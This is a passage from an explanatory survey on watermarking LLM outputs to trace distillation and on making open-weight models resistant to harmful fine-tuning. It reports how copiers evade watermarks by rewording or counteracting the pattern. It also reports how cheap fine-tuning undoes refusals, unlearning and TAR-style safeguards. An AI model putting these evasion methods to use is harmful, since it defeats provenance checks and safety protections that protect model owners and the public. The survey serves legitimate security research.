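With δ = 2, a favoured token's odds rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is favoured, that token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But if the model gives a 99.9% probability to a token that isn't favoured, that probability falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore rarely spoils text that has one right continuation, such as a line of code, but it is also hard to detect there.

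Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the favoured tokens. If a text has T tokens, g of them favoured, and each list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, the test computes

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Suppose 130 of a text's 200 tokens are favoured and each list covers half the vocabulary. Unmarked text would have about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.1, so z = 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which wrongly flags about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. In their experiment with δ = 2, marked passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, and 98.4% scored above the threshold.

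### How a student inherits the pattern

A student that learns to predict a teacher's tokens also learns which tokens the teacher favours after particular words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* and called it *radioactivity*, a term earlier researchers introduced for marked images. They had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 marked instructions and answers, mixed these with unmarked ones in different proportions, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on each mixture.

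The strength of the evidence depended on what the owner could see. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the student had not trained on marked text.

| Owner's access to the student | Owner has the answers the copier collected | Owner has only similar marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Has the parameters | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
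| Can only send questions | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked |

Access to the student's parameters matters because the pattern appears only after word sequences that occurred in the marked training text. An owner with the parameters can run marked text through the student and check which token it predicts at each point. Without them, the owner has to collect about 10,000 of the student's answers and score only the passages that follow those sequences.

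Account records can help detect copying by narrowing down which answers the copier used. When 5% of the training data was watermarked and the student's parameters were available, the test's p-value was about 10⁻⁶ if 0.1% of the owner's stored answers had been used to train the student, and below 10⁻³⁰ if 10% had.

Without the right exclusions, the test can produce a false positive against a developer who never trained on watermarked text. Sander and colleagues gave watermarked questions to a student model that had never trained on such text. The average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, even though they counted each distinct sequence of tokens only once. When they also excluded every token that followed a word sequence found in the question, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of a model with no such training.

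The student's average score on four benchmarks was 15.8% after training on unmarked text and 15.7% after training on fully marked text. This is weak evidence that watermarks leave learning intact, because the student had also scored 15.7% before fine-tuning. In a later, more informative experiment, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*) trained a student on 200,000 marked answers. The student's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, reasoning and writing, rose from 2.64 out of 10 to between 3.86 and 4.24, depending on the watermark.

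### Removing the pattern

Pan and colleagues then tried three ways to keep those gains without the watermark. A copier can have another model reword the answers before training, either ignoring the watermark or steering away from an estimate of its pattern. The copier can also train on the marked answers and counteract the estimated pattern whenever the student writes. The table gives results for one version of the favoured-list watermark, using 30,000 tokens of the student's text.

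| Copier's method | p-value | Student's MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 |
| Reword the answers | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Reword them against the estimated pattern | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Counteract the pattern as the student writes | 0.012 | 4.02 |

Across six watermark settings, plain rewording of the training text lowered the student's MT-Bench score by 15% to 32%, and targeted rewording lowered it by 26% to 51%. The rewording model was weaker than the teacher, so it replaced good training text with worse text. Counteracting the watermark pattern after training changed the score by −5% to +1% and took 3.6 hours to prepare, compared with more than 30 for rewording.

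This last method seems less thorough than Pan and colleagues describe. In the setting above, the p-value fell from 0.099 with 10,000 tokens to 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000. If the trend continued, about 100,000 tokens would be enough to reach z = 4, and an owner could easily collect that many. The method also works only while the copier controls how the student generates text. If the copier published the student's parameters, the owner could run the student without the correction.

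Some ordinary choices weaken the pattern even when nobody is trying to remove it. One is how many preceding tokens the provider uses to determine the list. With two preceding tokens, SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in Gemini, left no detectable trace in a million tokens of the student's text. Training the student on several teachers also weakens the pattern. When half of the answers came from a teacher with a different watermark, the p-value for the favoured-list watermark rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹. With more teachers, each using its own key, detection became harder still, while the student's performance stayed about the same.

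Further training also weakens the pattern. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a marked student again on text written by people, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, even for a test with access to the student's parameters. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models that had learned to produce a watermark lost the ability when fine-tuned on normal text.

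### Fingerprints designed to pass to students

An ordinary watermark reaches the student only as a side effect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed one for that purpose. They adapted antidistillation sampling, which chooses tokens that would harm a student, to choose tokens that would teach it the favoured-list pattern. For each candidate token t, the method adds to the teacher's logit an amount proportional to

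qₜ · (1 − L) if t is favoured, or −qₜ · L if it is not

Here qₜ is the probability a proxy student gives to the token, and L is the total probability it gives to all favoured tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "So" 60%, "Hmm" 30% and "fiber" 10%, and the favoured tokens are "So" and "fiber". Then L = 0.7, and the amounts for the three tokens are 0.18, −0.21 and 0.03 respectively. An ordinary watermark would raise both favoured tokens equally, but the fingerprint hardly raises the nonsensical "fiber".

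Xu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with 100 students trained on marked answers and 100 trained on unmarked ones. They assumed the owner could only send the student questions and did not know its design. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, the fingerprint identified 55% of the marked ones, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark. With only 100 unmarked students, though, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

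Achieving this detection rate makes the answers less accurate for honest customers. The teacher's accuracy was 67% with the fingerprint and 66% with the ordinary watermark, well below the 88.9% reported earlier for the same teacher without protection. The copier may lose less accuracy than honest customers do, because a student of the same design as the proxy learned almost as well from fingerprinted answers as from unmarked ones. A provider could fingerprint only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, but the test weakens as the marked share of the student's data falls.

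Providers can also mark text without lowering its quality. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) do this in *TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta. The key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token a random-looking number R between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the largest

R^(1/p)

where p is the model's own probability for that token. Suppose one token has p = 0.7 and R = 0.5, and another has p = 0.3 and R = 0.9. The results are about 0.37 and 0.70, so the model writes the second token. Averaged over all keys, each token still appears with exactly its original probability. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, which someone with the key can check. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality.

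### A stronger test without the parameters

The usual test finds little of such a watermark in a student that the owner can only question. In October 2026, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) proposed a more sensitive one in *Watermark Basins*. It compares whole collections of text instead of counting tokens:

1. The owner collects the suspect's answers and computes how a small, fixed model's parameters would have to change to make those answers more likely.
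2. The owner does the same for the teacher's answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers.
3. After removing the directions of change that unmarked models share, the owner ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely each one's direction matches the suspect's.

If the suspect model never learned from the marked answers, the real key has the same chance of ranking first as each decoy, which is 1 in 1,000. For each version of the watermark, the team trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on marked mathematics answers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test identified 79% of the students trained on the most detectable version, while the older test identified 29%. For the least detectable version, the new test identified 45% and the older test 1.3%.

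The new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data was marked. It also found almost nothing when the owner asked the student models trained on mathematics about programming or general topics, so the owner has to guess what the copier wanted to learn.

Reinforcement learning after distillation left the watermark detectable, but further training on other people's reasoning traces almost hid it. With the easiest version, detection fell from 100% to 1% at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the students' GSM8K accuracy rose by 4.8 points. This result is evidence against Chang and colleagues' suggestion that evading detection means giving up the ability that motivated the copying. With access to the parameters and the copier's own training text, the owner could still identify 82% of these students.

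### Tracing pictures

SIREN does for pictures what these fingerprints do for text. An artist adds a faint coating to each picture, designed so that an image generator fine-tuned on the pictures learns the coating along with their content. The artist can then test the generator's output for the coating. Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 819 coated pictures of Pokémon characters and used it to generate 1,000 new pictures. SIREN traced all 1,000, at a threshold meant to allow one false alarm in a billion.

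The image-editing models described earlier removed the coating. Older cleaning methods also worked to some degree. Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model reduced the share of traced pictures to 10.1%, and compressing and rebuilding the pictures reduced it to 59.1%. Each method cleaned the pictures before fine-tuning, so the generator had little of the coating left to learn.

*HMARK* (2025) hides a short message in pictures and reports that the message passes reliably to a fine-tuned generator. It scored 1.0 for detection, compared with 0.532 for an earlier watermark called Recipe, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. But SIREN also survived fine-tuning, which is a different test from surviving an image editor.

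### Using a watermark as evidence

A watermark could still discourage copying if model owners can act on the evidence it provides. Pan and colleagues quote terms of use from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that forbid customers to train competing models on the companies' outputs. To enforce such terms, a company has to show that a particular model was trained on outputs from the company's own models.

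How low the false-positive rate has to be depends on how the company found its suspect:

odds after a positive test = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The best result of the October test was 79% detection with 0.1% false positives. If account records already put the chance of copying at 50%, a positive result raises the odds to 790 to 1, which should be ample for a civil claim, where the usual standard is "more likely than not". But if the company tests every model on the market and one in a hundred is a copy, the odds after a positive result are only about 8 to 1, so about one accusation in nine would be false. To be 99.9% sure in that situation, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 125,000.

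The October test cannot reach that rate with 999 decoys. It would need about 125,000 decoys, and the teacher would have to generate 512 answers under each, or 64 million in total. The token-counting tests can produce much smaller p-values, but mostly when the owner has the student's parameters. A court might order a copier to hand over the parameters, though probably not a copier in another country.

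A small p-value also rules out only coincidence as an explanation for the match. The developer might still have trained on marked text that other people posted online, or on the output of another model that had copied the teacher. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* adds that someone could imitate a company's watermark to damage its reputation. The owner would also have to prove that it chose the key before testing the suspect model, since anyone who tries thousands of keys will eventually find one that seems to match.

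Providers already watermark text, but mainly to identify AI-generated content. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic marks the output of Claude models released since August 2026. Anthropic says it is also adding watermarks to older models, in line with its commitments under a code of practice. It warns that Sonnet 4.6's output may not carry the watermark reliably if a customer changes settings such as the temperature.

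Apparently no provider has yet publicly used a watermark to support a claim of distillation. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that companies making such accusations lacked statistically grounded ways to prove them. The accusations described earlier relied largely on account records and patterns of use, which can show who collected the answers. A watermark could show that a particular model was trained on those answers.

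## Can a released model be made unable to learn harmful skills?

Nobody has yet released a model that cannot learn a harmful skill, but developers can make the learning slower and more expensive. Safeguards added to a finished model have usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, mainly because whoever fine-tunes the model then has to find that material elsewhere.

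In the earlier cases, the protector published data or sold answers. Here the protector is a developer who publishes a model's parameters, or *weights*, for anyone to download. The trainer fine-tunes the model for a purpose the developer wants to prevent, such as getting help with a biological weapon. Developers usually train chat models to refuse such requests, but a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that developers also cannot control who uses a published model or filter its inputs and outputs. Any lasting safeguard therefore has to be in the weights.

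### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) set a limited goal: someone with a harmful purpose should gain nothing by starting from the published model. They measured the gain as

best score after fine-tuning the published model − best score after training from random parameters

with the same number of examples in both cases. The safeguard works if the result is zero or less. "Best" means that the trainer may try many settings and keep whichever works.

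Suppose the loss on the harmful task depends on a single parameter and is low only near zero. An ordinary model might start at 2, on a steep slope, and reach zero in a few steps. The protector looks for a starting point such as 10, on a nearly flat stretch that ends at 5. If the slope there is 0.01 and the trainer's step size is 1, 64 steps move the parameter by only 0.64. With a step size of 10, 64 steps are enough to cross the flat stretch. A safeguard that works against one way of training can therefore fail against another.

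The team's method, MLAC, searches for such starting points by rehearsing what the trainer will do:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps.
2. Measure the copy's loss on that task after each step.
3. Adjust the original model so that these losses rise while its loss on a permitted task stays low.

The team tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. The permitted task was to identify people's professions from short biographies, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. The team replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a model with random parameters could learn the blocked task from ten examples. After fine-tuning, the protected model was no better at identifying gender than one trained from random parameters, however many examples the simulated trainer had. Rehearsing 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to block a trainer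 who took up to 1,000. An older method that removed information about gender without any rehearsal had no effect.

This was a small demonstration with one blocked task. The protector also has to know in advance which task to block, and has to collect examples of it.

### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to protect a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

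loss on harmless text + α · (distance between the representations of harmful text and random noise) − β · loss on harmful text

The first term keeps the model useful. The middle term targets information about harmful text in the model's internal layers, which a trainer could otherwise use to recover harmful answers. The last term makes those answers unlikely.

The team fine-tuned the model on 10,000 harmful questions and answers, then used a classifier to rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The unprotected model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate. With RepNoise, the score reached 0.12 or 0.13. Without the middle term, the score rose to at least 0.70, so making harmful answers unlikely gave almost no protection by itself.

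### TAR's inner and outer loops

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, combined both ideas in a method called TAR. It begins with *unlearning*, which means changing a finished model so that it no longer shows some knowledge. In this case, the team pushed the model's representations of dangerous text towards random directions. TAR then trains the model to stay that way:

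1. In the inner loop, it simulates several trainers, each of whom fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
2. It measures how well each copy has recovered the dangerous knowledge.
3. In the outer loop, it changes the original model so that future copies will recover less, while keeping its other abilities close to where they were.

The team repeated the outer loop 750 times. Written as one problem, TAR solves

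min over θ of λ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated trainer has fine-tuned it, and E is the average over those trainers. L_TR is low when the fine-tuned copy still lacks the harmful skill, L_retain is low when the model keeps its other abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two. Calculating exactly how a change to θ would alter the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation, so TAR treats the change made by fine-tuning as a fixed amount added to θ.

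The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team tried to maximize the copy's loss on dangerous text, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of fine-tuning and then fell again. Maximizing the uncertainty of the copy's predictions worked better because it hindered the simulated trainer at every step.

The team applied TAR to Llama 3 8B and tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to weapons knowledge. Random guessing would get 25% right. The table compares TAR with RMU, a widely used unlearning method. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over up to 26 different attempts to restore the knowledge, most of them 500 steps long.

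| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after fine-tuning | TAR, before and after fine-tuning | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These results were impressive on average, though the model lost about ten points of general knowledge. But an average is a poor measure of security, because a real trainer would use whichever attempt worked. If 25 attempts left a model at 25% and one restored it to 70%, the average would still be under 27%. Tamirisa and colleagues did report that some kinds of fine-tuning worked better than others. A version of TAR meant to preserve refusals was also much weaker. After fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around the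 refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### The same safeguards, tested again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the models each method's developers had published. They started with the original code and settings and repeated each attempt five times with different random choices during training.

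This alone reversed the earlier conclusions. The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in a fixed order. When the order varied, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as an unprotected model at two of the three learning rates. The original TAR study reported that two of three particular attempts failed completely and the third restored biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the retest, the best run of each attempt exceeded 60%. Standard training software and slightly different settings made the attempts succeed more consistently.

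Part of TAR's apparent strength came from unstable training. The protected model's gradients were extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which could ruin the model before it learned anything. This only hinders trainers who don't adjust the training settings.

The first published TAR model still had the knowledge it was supposed to lose. It scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the usual test format, but over 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, without any fine-tuning. TAR's developers released a second version that fixed this problem, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model.

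Qi and colleagues recommend making narrower claims, like those made for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

Later tests have mostly found that unlearning does not prevent relearning. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B that had gone through several well-known unlearning methods. Some versions took longer to relearn at low learning rates, but all of them relearned once the experimenters had tried enough rates. *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models to make such comparisons fairer.

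New designs keep appearing. In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reported a method that kept an unlearning score of 0.64 after fine-tuning on 60 examples of the forbidden material, compared with 0.37 for ordinary unlearning. A determined trainer, however, would use thousands of examples.

Developers rarely report fine-tuning their open models for harmful purposes before release to see what would happen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test.

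### Leaving the knowledge out

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead filtered dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter discarded documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the stricter filter would have discarded. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

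The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On biosecurity questions they performed close to chance, at least when they could not see a list of possible answers. (With a list, even a program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% on the original WMDP questions.)

The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text.

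Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from doing well, but no combination of safeguards worked when someone both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such a passage could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. Their test can't settle this, because they designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract. A model might help more with passages its user can't understand.

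The approach also seems to work only for knowledge. Models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to make toxic, probably because being abusive requires no specialised knowledge. The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores instead of lowering them.

### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. A model trained with whole documents removed matched an unfiltered one trained with about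 1/30 as much compute.

Rathi and Radford then counted how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level. At the largest size, undoing the word-level filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* also removed whole documents, so the large advantage it found for filtering over unlearning may not hold everywhere. But Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which probably improves quickly as the model picks up their style and vocabulary, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer expert questions, which requires particular facts.

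A developer can also train the model to get worse at predicting the removed documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. A model with about a billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

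Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text. After longer fine-tuning, the model did about as well on medical questions as one with a word-level filter. Suppression also made it somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a model to store unwanted knowledge in particular parameters, which the developer then removes. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, this slowed the relearning of biology more than strict filtering did, but only for the first 150 steps of fine-tuning (about 39 million tokens).

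The least encouraging test used specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost ability almost completely. This took more computing for larger models, but cost no more than about $80 even for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

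Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable training text. O'Brien and colleagues themselves described 300 million tokens as "not a very large amount". Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands.

### Is missing information the whole explanation?

Filtering is usually said to work well because fine-tuning can't revive knowledge a model never had. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether this fully accounts for the results in *Deep Ignorance*. Two networks with different parameter values can compute exactly the same outputs and still respond differently to training.

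A model with two parameters shows why. Suppose its output is a × b, so that a = 2 and b = 3 give the same output as a = 6 and b = 1. If a trainer wants to raise the output and takes a small gradient step of size η, the output grows by about

η · (a² + b²)

That is 13η for the first version and 37η for the second, so the second learns almost three times as fast, although both contain the same information.

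In the *Deep Ignorance* models, rewriting parameters in this way could change which model recovered faster. Some of the measured resistance may therefore come from how the parameters happened to be arranged, which a trainer could change. The finding applies to particular fine-tuning runs of limited length, and it doesn't show that filtering is useless, since a filtered model still has to get the missing facts from another source. But slow recovery in one test doesn't prove that a model lacks all the groundwork for a skill, because harmless training data can teach some of it.

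### How this differs from protecting data

Once a model is published, its copies can't be recalled, just as with a published picture. As with face cloaks, the trainer acts after the protection is fixed and can look for ways around it. Once one person restores a harmful skill and shares the resulting model, everyone else can download it without repeating the work.

The developer of a model still has an advantage that an artist lacks. A cloaked picture has to show people the very thing that the artist wants to keep from a model, so the trainer already holds the information and only has to get past the perturbation. A developer can leave the dangerous information out altogether. The trainer then has to find it and pay for the training:

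trainer's cost = the smaller of (finding data + fine-tuning) and (getting the skill another way)

Fine-tuning itself seems to cost little compared with obtaining the data. O'Brien and colleagues put the cost of creating the WMDP datasets and tests at more than $200,000, and they suggest that good data on a truly dangerous subject could cost a trainer tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. If the data cost $50,000 and the computing $100, data would account for 99.8% of the total. For the protein models, however, the missing sequences were in a standard scientific database, so computing was almost the whole cost. Filtering is therefore more useful the harder it is for a trainer to find and assemble the missing data.

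The second half of the formula limits what any one developer can achieve. If another developer publishes an equally capable model without a safeguard, the trainer can use that model instead. Henderson and colleagues likewise pointed out that restricting access to models works only if everyone who can train a comparable model also restricts access.

### When the developer keeps the weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. The customer uploads examples, and the company runs the training and hosts the result. The company can inspect the examples, test the new model before the customer uses it, monitor its answers and close the account. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could also filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data and give only trusted users access to a separate database containing it.

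Control over the training process doesn't guarantee a strong safeguard. Rosati and colleagues compared RepNoise with *Security Vectors*, a method that only a provider can use. The provider trains a small add-on to produce harmful answers, then attaches it to the model during the customer's fine-tuning. Because the add-on already fits the harmful examples, the model should have little left to learn from them, which is also the idea behind error-minimising noise in pictures. After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, the model's harmfulness score was 0.08 at the lowest learning rate but 0.66 at the highest, close to the 0.73 of an unprotected model. Qi and colleagues note that customers can remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning services, and that monitoring these services may be difficult.

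But a provider can repair a safeguard after it fails. It can limit the learning rate, replace the add-on or stop offering fine-tuning, and the change applies to every customer at once. TAR's developers could publish a corrected version of their model, but they could not update the copies people had already downloaded.
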